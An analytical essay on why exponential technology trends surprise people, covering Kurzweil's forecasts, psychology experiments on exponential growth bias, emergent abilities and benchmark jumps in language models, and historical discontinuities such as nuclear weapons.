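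Kurzweil also tells the older story of the chessboard. The inventor of chess asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The whole board comes to 18 million trillion grains. The emperor starts to take notice about halfway, at 4 billion grains. The inventor had told him the rule, so he could have calculated the total before he agreed.

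### How much notice doubling gives

Suppose people take notice once a technology has reached a fraction f of the level that a goal requires. If its doubling time is D, it reaches f × 2^(t/D) of that level after t years, and it reaches the goal when this equals 1. Therefore:

warning time = D × log2(1/f)

At 1% of the goal, 6.6 doublings remain. The table gives the warning time for three doubling times. The longest is the recent doubling time for AI chip performance per dollar, and the shortest is a little less than the recent doubling time for training compute.

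| Share of the goal when people take notice | Doubling every 1.7 years | Doubling every year | Doubling every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 years | 3.3 years | 1.1 years |
| 1% | 11.3 years | 6.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 0.1% | 16.9 years | 10.0 years | 3.3 years |

Steady exponential growth keeps the same percentage rate as it nears a goal, so going from 0.01% of the goal to 1% takes as long as going from 1% to 100%. It has no "knee of the curve", the point after which Kurzweil says a trend turns explosive. On an ordinary chart, rescaling the vertical axis moves the apparent bend, and on a logarithmic chart the bend disappears. The supposed knee is the level at which people start to care, which depends on the people and the goal.

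Someone who expects straight-line progress gets much less warning. A technology that doubles every year and has reached 1% of its goal gained half a percentage point last year. At that pace, the remaining 99 points would take 198 years, but if the doubling continues they will take only 6.6. The next table repeats the calculation for each year.

| Share of the goal reached | Wait expected from last year's gain | Actual wait |
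|---|---|---|
| 1% | 198 years | 6.6 years |
| 2% | 98 years | 5.6 years |
| 4% | 48 years | 4.6 years |
| 8% | 23 years | 3.6 years |
| 16% | 10.5 years | 2.6 years |
| 32% | 4.3 years | 1.6 years |
| 64% | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |

The expected wait falls by a century in the first year. Anyone who kept their old forecasts would see the wait fall by at least half every year, which should be a warning. But someone who takes a goal seriously only when they expect it within ten years would start 2.6 years before it is reached. If the technology doubled every four months, they would start 1.1 years before.

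When people extend a trend in a straight line, the size and even the direction of their mistake depend on what they measure. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought 1/57 of a brain's computing power. On the recent trend, it would buy a whole brain's worth in ten years, but a straight line through the last year's gain on that trend would take about 167 years to get there. Measured as a price, a brain's worth of computing cost $57,000, down by about $29,000 in a year. A straight line through that fall would bring the price to $1,000 in two years.

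### The Human Genome Project

Kurzweil's main historical example is the Human Genome Project, which set out in 1990 to read all of human DNA within 15 years. By his account, biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome, so many thought the whole job would take a century or more. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress*, he adds that researchers had collected only 1% by the halfway point. He considers this "right on schedule" because the amount of data was doubling every year. According to the Long Now Foundation's summary of one of his talks (2005), the sceptics thought partway through that events were proving them right.

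His numbers are consistent. If the project had sequenced 0.01% of the genome in its first year and doubled its output every year, it would have sequenced 1.3% after seven years and all of it after a little over 13. It announced completion in April 2003, twelve and a half years after it began.

The sceptics expected sequencing to speed up, so they weren't making the linear mistake, but they underestimated how much faster it would get. At a constant one ten-thousandth of the genome a year, the work would have taken 10,000 years, so a forecast of a century assumed that sequencing would become 100 times faster on average.

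The project's progress was also less smooth than yearly doubling suggests. In the early years, much of the work went into mapping the chromosomes and sequencing smaller genomes, such as that of yeast. Large-scale sequencing of human DNA began with pilot projects in 1996. The share sequenced by the halfway point was therefore low partly because the project did other work first.

In 1998 a private company, Celera, announced that it would sequence the genome within three years, using a new generation of automated machines. The public project moved its deadlines forward and bought faster machines too. Its annual funding also rose several-fold between 1990 and 2003. The extra funding accounts for perhaps two or three of the 13 doublings, so most of the gain must have come from better methods and shifting effort to sequencing.

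When the Human Genome Project had sequenced 1% of the genome, an observer who assumed yearly doubling would have predicted the completion date about right, but could not have known that a competitor would appear. The people running the project had a better reason for confidence, since their 15-year plan relied on sequencing becoming much cheaper. The definition of "complete" was also somewhat flexible, as the 2003 sequence lacked about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that researchers didn't finish until 2022.

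### Experiments on exponential growth

Psychologists have studied the mistake of treating exponential growth as linear since the 1970s. In an experiment by Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria (1975), people saw a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and predicted its value five years later. If the growth continued at the same rate, the index would reach about 22,000.

Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), summarise the results with a formula. When a quantity grows as e^(bx), people extrapolate as if it grew as:

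(α × e^(βb))^x

Here β is the share of the true exponent that people take into account. For most people it was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. If α is 1, someone with a β of 0.20 treats an index that grows 2.7-fold a year as if it grew by 22% a year, and predicts about 400 five years later. Kurzweil's linear observer would add the last year's gain five more times and predict 613, so by this formula people can underestimate growth even more than this observer would.

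The 1975 experiment is weak evidence by itself. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls it "seriously flawed" and criticises researchers for citing it for decades without noticing its errors. But later experiments with other tasks also found that people underestimate exponential growth.

The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman (2009) studied the problem in household finance, where compound interest makes debts and savings grow exponentially. They define exponential growth bias as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". Households with more of this bias borrowed more and saved less. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, the protocol for a review of the research, notes that even people with advanced training in mathematics have the bias.

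The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test how people perceive real exponential growth. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers and colleagues (2020) asked Americans to estimate the total number of cases on each of the five days from 17 to 21 March. The estimates formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. On average, they understated the growth by 45.7%. The participants were estimating figures from the week just past, so people misjudge exponential growth when looking back as well as when forecasting.

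*Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* describes follow-up experiments in which participants were given the doubling time and estimated how cases would develop over the next 15 days. Some participants also worked through the intermediate steps. This help reduced the bias, and those who received it supported social distancing more than the control group did.

Describing growth by its doubling time also helps. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) asked students how far a disease would spread from 974 cases in 30 days. They gave one group daily growth rates and the other nearly equivalent doubling times.

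| Description of the growth | Correct answer | Median answer | Share of answers showing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% a day | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
| Doubling every 8 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| 26% a day | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |

For the faster disease, the median answer was 67 times too low when students were given the growth rate and four times too low when they were given the doubling time. The typical student who saw "26% a day" thought it would take 30 days to reach a number of cases that the disease would actually reach on day 12. For the typical student who saw the doubling time, the disease would reach the number expected for day 30 on day 24. Students did worst when asked how many cases people would avoid by slowing the growth from 26% to 9% a day. The answer is about 986,000, but the median estimate was 8,600.

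Charts with a logarithmic axis can also help. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), 521 people extended trends in scatterplots. They were accurate on straight trends but underestimated noisy exponential ones, and a logarithmic axis reduced the error. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 volunteers saw 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and estimated the number of cases on day 30 more accurately with a logarithmic axis. These results support Kurzweil's advice to plot technology that way.

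Showing people a longer record of exponential growth does not help them extrapolate it, according to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*. People can apply a growth factor reasonably well, but they choose one that is too small.

People predict exponential change better when the measure is inverted, so that it falls instead of rising. Timmers and Wagenaar showed 35 students series that fell exponentially from 1971 to 1975. The students had 30 seconds for each series and were told not to use formal mathematics. Some predicted the value in 1980, and the best quarter of their answers were about right. Others predicted when the series would reach a given level. The correct year was always 1980, and about three-quarters of their answers were no later than 1982. People might therefore judge the arrival of brain-scale computing better from its falling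 price than from the rising power that $1,000 buys.

Few people seem to realise that they need help with exponential growth. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, participants greatly overestimated their accuracy even with money at stake. A calculator can fix arithmetic errors, but not a misunderstanding of how the growth works.

Most of these experiments tested students or the general public, often on quick, intuitive judgments. Chip companies instead plan with schedules that assume exponential progress. The bias is therefore a poor explanation for surprise among people whose job is to follow the trend, though it explains the public's surprise well.

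### Surprises that extrapolation cannot prevent

Anyone who extends a published trend with a stable doubling time gets long notice of where it is heading. Moravec and Kurzweil told readers decades ago that $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing, and they erred by predicting it too early.

Even the acceleration in Kurzweil's curve would not have caused much surprise. On the curve, $1,000 bought a millionth of a brain's computing power in 2002. Someone who assumed that the doubling time would stay at 1.2 years would have expected $1,000 to buy as much computing power as a brain in late 2025 instead of late 2022, an error of three years in a forecast of more than two decades. Someone who assumed linear growth would have expected to wait about two million years.

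Even someone who extrapolates exponentially can be surprised if they don't see the right measure. Kurzweil's example is the Internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes (connected computers) in two years during the 1980s while the public paid no attention. A decade later, it grew from 20 million to 80 million in two years, and everyone noticed. The number of nodes doubled every year in both periods, so anyone tracking the number when it was 20,000 could have expected it to reach 20 million ten years later.

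A public measure can also mislead. In Moravec's data, the computing power used by AI programs stayed flat for three decades, then rose a hundredfold. Anyone who extrapolated from those three decades just before the rise would have predicted no change.

The growth rate itself may change. Suppose a technology has reached 1% of its goal and its doubling time suddenly drops from a year to four months. Someone who had correctly extrapolated the old trend would expect 6.6 years of warning and get 2.2. A logarithmic chart would not have helped, just as it would not have helped an observer in 1940 foresee the electronic computer. Rates can also fall, as the rate for ordinary processors has since 2005, and then anyone extrapolating the old trend will warn too early. Kurzweil sees a related mistake in the stock-market boom of 1997–2000, when investors expected far more growth than even an exponential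 trend could produce.

All of this assumes that people know what level the goal requires, and that abilities improve in step with computing. If either assumption is uncertain, the fraction f in the formula is uncertain too.

Kurzweil's forecasts are least reliable where he has no measured trend to extend. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he recalls a Nobel Prize-winning biologist who expected self-replicating nanotechnology to take a hundred years. Kurzweil agreed that it would take that long at the current pace, but argued that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so it would take only 25 years. (If the rate doubles smoothly, the answer is 30.) He was making this argument by 2001, and nobody has yet announced such technology.

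At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that it would take five to ten years. No such drug had reached the market by 2013, and the newer weight-loss drugs work largely by making people want to eat less.

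## Can smooth growth in computing make an ability appear suddenly?

A computing trend can predict when a goal will be reached only if abilities improve in step with computing power. Smooth growth in computing might still produce a sudden result in three ways. People may count only complete successes, so a gradually improving skill goes unnoticed until it passes a threshold. A task may need several components, and nothing works until the last one is in place. Or, after computing has been getting cheaper for years, someone may spend far more on it or use it with a better method.

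### Steady gains from exponential growth

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared ability with computing power in five fields: chess, Go, US weather forecasting, predicting the shapes of proteins, and BP's exploratory drilling for oil at sea. In each field, ten times as much computing added roughly the same amount to performance:

performance = a + b × log10(computing power)

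Here a is a constant and b is the gain from a tenfold increase in computing. When computing grows exponentially, its logarithm rises by the same amount each year, so performance rises in a straight line.

| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Growth in computing per year | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 38% | 7 years |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 95% | 3.5 years |
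| Weather, three days ahead | error a third of a degree Fahrenheit smaller | 51% | 5.6 years |
| Protein shapes | 6.7 points out of 100 | 145% | 2.6 years |
| Oil drilling (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 70% | 4.3 years |

Elo points measure playing strength. A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent in their games. A chess program needs 45 times as much computing to gain 400 Elo points, which takes about 12 years at the average pace. Gaining them in one year would require a 45-fold increase in its computing that year.

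This is evidence against sudden jumps in the measure itself. Forecasts of the temperature three days ahead were off by 5.8°F on average in 1972 and by 3.0°F in 2017. The error fell slowly even though the weather service's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. Straight-line forecasts, which fail badly for computing power, would have worked well for these abilities.

Even the chance of beating a particular opponent changes slowly. Chess programs gained 37.6 Elo points a year on average. At that rate, programs take 21 years to go from scoring 9% against a given champion to scoring 91%, but the public remembers only one match in the middle of that period.

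The evidence is better for some fields than for others. The protein result comes from only five systems, because few teams report how much computing they use. For oil, Thompson and colleagues planned to study four companies but trusted the data for only one. They also got the 43 points only after removing an opposing trend of about 14 points a year, as BP ran out of easy places to drill.

More generally, software improved along with hardware. Thompson and colleagues find that computing power explains 49% to 94% of the variation in performance, depending on the field, but this may include gains that came from better programs. Performance could also still be surprising, because in both chess and Go the typical program was above or below the trend line by about five years' worth of average progress.

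### Changes in money and method

Falling spending can keep programs from improving for decades, even as computing gets cheaper. Moravec describes such a stall from the mid-1960s to the late 1980s, when the budget for each AI research computer roughly halved every two years. Computing power per dollar doubled every two years over the same period, so AI programs still had only about 1 MIPS to run on.

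Moravec's chart *AI's Sudden Boil* shows the cost of a research computer settling at a few thousand dollars around 1990. The computing power available to AI programs then doubled every year, reaching 10 MIPS in 1993, 30 in 1995, over 100 in 1997 and 1,000 in 2000.

Price-performance rose only somewhat faster in the 1990s than before. Someone who followed only the price of computing would have expected AI programs to become about 30,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990. To predict the sudden change in the 1990s, they would also have needed to notice that budgets per machine couldn't keep falling once researchers were using ordinary personal computers.

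Chess programs avoided the stall because computer companies lent their best machines for the prestige and researchers built special chess hardware. Ratings rose steadily from 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, the year IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Moravec rates Deep Blue's chess chips as equal to a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS, roughly 30,000 times the power available to an ordinary AI program that year. With power doubling every year, ordinary programs would have needed another 15 years to reach that level.

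In general, if price-performance doubles every D years, someone who spends m times the usual budget reaches a given level of computing early by:

D × log2(m) years

At the recent doubling time of 1.7 years for AI chips, spending 1,000 times as much brings a result forward by 17 years. Anyone who expects the result only once it is affordable on a normal budget will therefore be surprised.

Thompson and colleagues find that the cost of the computers used for Go peaked in 2008 and again in 2016, just as the cost for chess had peaked with Deep Blue. In 2008 the makers of a program called MoGo ran it on supercomputers, using a new method that judges a move by sampling many possible continuations of the game. In 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players ever, with about 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue. The astrophysicist Piet Hut had said in 1997 that it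 might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat humans at Go, but it took 19.

Better methods can matter as much as money. By reducing the computing an ability requires, they can make it possible on machines people already own, without any change in the price of computing. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary personal computer from 1994. Such a machine had only tens of MIPS, so better software can replace tens of thousands of times as much hardware. Nobody could actually have had that software in 1994, because programmers needed decades and much faster computers to develop it.

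### The pass mark and the dispute over emergence

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, and their average error falls smoothly as training compute grows. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance, but scores rose sharply once models reached a certain size. They called such abilities emergent and argued that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models.

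For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of short arithmetic problems until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23 FLOP. On another test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute, later passed the test without the changes they had proposed.

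These jumps are less sudden in time than in scale. With training compute doubling every 5.2 months, an eightfold increase takes about 16 months.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has L tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts. If errors are independent:

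accuracy = p^L

Now suppose that a model's error rate on each token halves every year and that the answer has ten tokens.

| Year | Error rate per token | Perfect answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 25% | 6% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 26% |
| 3 | 6.25% | 52% |
| 4 | 3.1% | 73% |

On a test with 100 questions, the first model would probably get every answer wrong. Its developers couldn't tell it apart from a model with no ability, even though half of its tokens were right.

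A strict pass mark makes the jump even sharper. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a hidden score that rises with the logarithm of a model's size. If the test records only whether the score is above a threshold, every model below a certain size gets 0 and every model above it gets 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but added many more test questions, even the small models scored better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing. They also produced "emergent" abilities in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh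 enough score.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that error was falling while scores stayed near chance. But they noted that strict scoring of long answers couldn't explain jumps on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice. They also couldn't use the smooth fall in error to predict the model size at which a score would rise.

Later studies found jumps that better scoring does not remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two multiple-choice exams by the probability a model assigned to the correct answer. Performance still began to rise only after the model's training error fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures. *Understanding AI from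 the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported cases.

The smooth measure may also give little warning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, points out that people usually care about complete success, such as whether a computer program works. Researchers may find the smooth measure only after the ability has appeared and they know what to look for. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore have a good explanation for many past surprises, but it helps prevent new ones only if someone is already tracking the right partial skill.

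### The last missing component

Some abilities do appear abruptly inside a model. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how small language models learn to continue a repeated sequence. To do this, a model needs both of two attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens it draws on. One links each token to the token before it, and the other finds an earlier match for the current token and copies what came next.

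The probability of the right answer stayed very low for much of the training and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. For most of the run, copies were saved at intervals of less than 1% of the training. Baherwani and colleagues then put the attention patterns from the copy made after the jump into the copy made before it. The earlier copy could then do most of the task, so everything else it needed must already have been there.

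When a model learned the skill depended partly on its random starting point. Models of the same size learned it at different times, and some of the smallest never did. All ten models in each of the two largest sizes learned it, and larger models learned it earlier on average.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) examined the role of chance using a model with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns). They replaced the values in its final layers with random ones and retrained 80 versions on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most versions scored near zero because they hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the versions split into one group near zero and another at or above the level of guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored around the level of guessing or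 higher. Two separate groups still appeared when they used a continuous measure.

So the probability that a model learns a skill can rise gradually, even though each model either has the skill or doesn't. Researchers with 80 small models can measure that rise, but a company that trains its largest model only once can't, and it may see a jump from one model to the next.

Monitoring a model's components can give some warning of a new ability. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small models on an artificial language and tracked one of the components they needed in order to copy repeated sequences. This component formed a median of 975 training steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of training. The best rule based on training error gave only 50 steps of warning.

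The alarm worked less well in a second language, where the same component was useful for something else. It gave false alarms in all ten models that Howe had prevented from learning the ability, although a rule that combined two signals avoided them. This is a single-author preprint about small models, and the method works only if researchers already know which component to look for. In a 100-day training run, 15% would be about two weeks, which is enough time to stop the run but leaves little time for anyone outside the company to prepare.

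Kurzweil's forecast for human-level machines has the same structure on a larger scale, since he says that enough hardware is necessary but not sufficient. If software is the last component to arrive, we can't predict when the ability will appear from the date when $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing.

### Single tests and a combined index

Some recent AI tests have gone from almost impossible to almost solved in about a year or less. ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. When the nonprofit ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

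The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, was about 5% in July 2025. Fourteen months later Astra scored 97.6%, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*. Epoch AI corrected mistakes in the problem set in between, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Those mistakes may have lowered the early score, but they can't explain most of the rise.

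Marking each answer as either right or wrong probably made the rise in mathematics look more sudden, but the underlying skill must also have improved quickly. If we treat each problem as an opponent of fixed strength, going from 5% to 97.6% takes about 1,150 Elo points. Chess programs needed about 30 years to gain that many.

Part of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 may come from better ways of running the models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tripled when OpenAI let the model keep its previous reasoning and condense long records of its work. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

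Astra's score also depends on its harness, the software that manages a model's memory and tools. Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness that ARC Prize uses for comparisons. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features. ARC Prize cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence, because the games are closed puzzles with fixed rules.

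Progress looks much steadier in Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the average of about 15 since 2024. The index kept rising at its usual pace while the best FrontierMath score went from 5% to almost 100%.

These results are compatible because each test covers a limited range of difficulty. Scores climb quickly as models pass through that range, then level off once the models can solve nearly everything. Harder tests then measure further progress. Many such curves combined can form an almost straight line, even if each one is steep. The index is therefore evidence that overall ability didn't jump, but it can't show which ability will appear next. Its units are also set by convention, so a 15-point gain in one year need not have the same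 practical value as a 15-point gain in another.

The steady line may partly reflect what companies choose to release. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on the index Anthropic uses, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

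The estimate includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi concedes that the public models alone could be read as steady progress with one jump, but argues that the unreleased models rule out that reading. If so, people who follow only public releases will be late to notice a change of pace.

METR considers the result very uncertain and gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speed-up. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't verify the conclusion.

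### Task lengths

METR also measures AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Unlike a percentage score, which can't exceed 100%, the horizon can keep growing as tasks get longer. In METR's table of January 2026, the horizon was one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. METR later lowered recent values by up to 20%.

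The doubling time depends on the period measured. In January, METR put it at 89 days for models since 2024, compared with about seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months.

A steady rise in the horizon can still change the success rate on any one task fairly quickly. Suppose models succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as their 50% horizon, and 20% of the time on tasks four times as long as it. The success rate on a given task then rises from 20% to 80% as the horizon doubles four times. That takes 16 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or 28 months if it doubles every seven.

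By May 2026 the test had too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but it considered any value above 16 hours unreliable. Beyond that point, the chart couldn't show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down.

The scale may be uneven below the ceiling as well. Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Among tasks that take people two to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved steadily would seem to leap through the first range and then slow down.

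Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests like METR's also exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work, using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. Such data include the unclear goals and interruptions that most tests leave out, but four months at one company is a short record for judging a trend.

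METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. Models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Counting useful designs is all-or-nothing scoring, so a count of zero doesn't show how close the models came.

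## How often have past technologies arrived with little warning?

Older technologies have also shown jumps like those on single AI tests. The research group AI Impacts spent several years looking for such jumps, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports the results for 37 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Ten events each advanced a trend by more than 100 years of progress at its previous rate. Five more were clear jumps of 10 to 100 years, and 48 others were smaller or less certain.

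### Turning a jump into years

The researchers began with about ninety suggestions. They asked on Facebook and Quora, searched Google Images for abrupt graphs, and offered rewards of $50 to $500 for good examples, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. For each promising case, they looked for a measure with enough historical data to show a trend.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how they converted each new record into years. When the earlier trend was a straight line, they used:

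size of jump in years = (new record − old record) / average yearly gain so far − years since the old record

(For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses logarithms.)

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The first, discovered in 1911, had to be within 4.2 kelvins (K) of absolute zero. By 1986 the record was 35 K, an average rise of 0.41 K a year. In 1987 a ceramic called YBCO reached 93 K. At the earlier rate, that 58 K gain would have taken 141 years instead of one, so YBCO arrived 140 years ahead of the earlier trend.

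Because the formula subtracts the time since the last record, a record that stalls for a century and then catches up all at once doesn't count as a jump.

A researcher then judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to be remarkable. AI Impacts calls the jumps that pass this test robust. The table lists the ten events with robust jumps of more than a century.

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
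|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
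| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per kilogram of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| YBCO, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Four of the ten are faster ways of crossing the Atlantic, so the list represents less variety than its length suggests.

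AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) finds that 12 of 38 trends had at least one robust jump equal to more than a century of progress at the previous rate. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump each year, or roughly 10% over 100 years. These jumps accounted for 14% of all the progress in the trends. Neither of the two AI trends, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition up to 2012, had a jump of even ten years.

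A jump may also signal faster progress to come. Grace noticed that 15 trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

### Nuclear weapons

The largest jump in the table is in the energy an explosive releases relative to the same weight of TNT. This ratio was roughly 0.5 for gunpowder, which dates from about 800, and about 2 for the best explosives of 1942, so it doubled twice in 1,140 years. For the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki it was about 4,500, another 11 doublings, which would have taken more than 6,000 years at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more exact data and gets about 7,000 years. Other ways of extending the old trend still give more than 3,000 years.

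The cost of explosive energy shows no such jump. The table gives estimates in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost of energy equal to a ton of TNT |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Nuclear bombs to 1946, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Nuclear bombs to 1946, including development | $111,000 |
| 3,000 nuclear weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

These estimates are rough. The $16,800 figure comes from an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission told an admiral that his bomb had cost about $25 million. That is $335 million in 2014 dollars, for an explosion equal to 20,000 tons of TNT. The 1920 prices cover only the explosive in a bomb, so they understate the cost of conventional weapons. With so little data, AI Impacts concludes only that the first nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper per unit of energy than conventional ones.

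The comparison also leaves out delivery. The B-29, which carried the first nuclear weapons, could lift about nine tons, so delivering 20,000 tons of TNT would have taken more than 2,000 flights. Many small bombs spread over a city do more damage than one explosion of the same energy, which reduces the nuclear bomb's advantage. But one aircraft could still do as much damage as a very large fleet, which was a jump in military capability even if the cost of explosive power did not change as sharply.

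Neither trend could have given any warning in 1938. Physics offered better clues. By the early 1920s, physicists knew from measurements of atomic masses roughly how much energy nuclei could release, but nobody knew how to release it.

### Who expected the bomb?

In *Nuclear Fission*, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) trace public talk of atomic energy back to 1900. The chemist Frederick Soddy warned in 1903 that the Earth might be a storehouse of explosives waiting for a detonator, and H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of using atomic energy as "moonshine". He was referring only to the means and knowledge then available, but people usually leave out that qualification when they quote him.

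In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction (*When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, If Anyone Builds It). If splitting one nucleus released two or more neutrons, each could split another nucleus, and the reaction would grow exponentially. Szilard applied for a patent and spent years looking for an element that would work.

Szilard had thought harder about chain reactions than anyone else, but by his own account in *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968), he had given up by 21 December 1938, when he asked the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That same month, chemists in Berlin found that uranium nuclei split when they absorb neutrons, which is now called fission. Szilard heard the news in January and immediately saw that fission might make a chain reaction possible. On 26 January he sent a telegram to stop the withdrawal.

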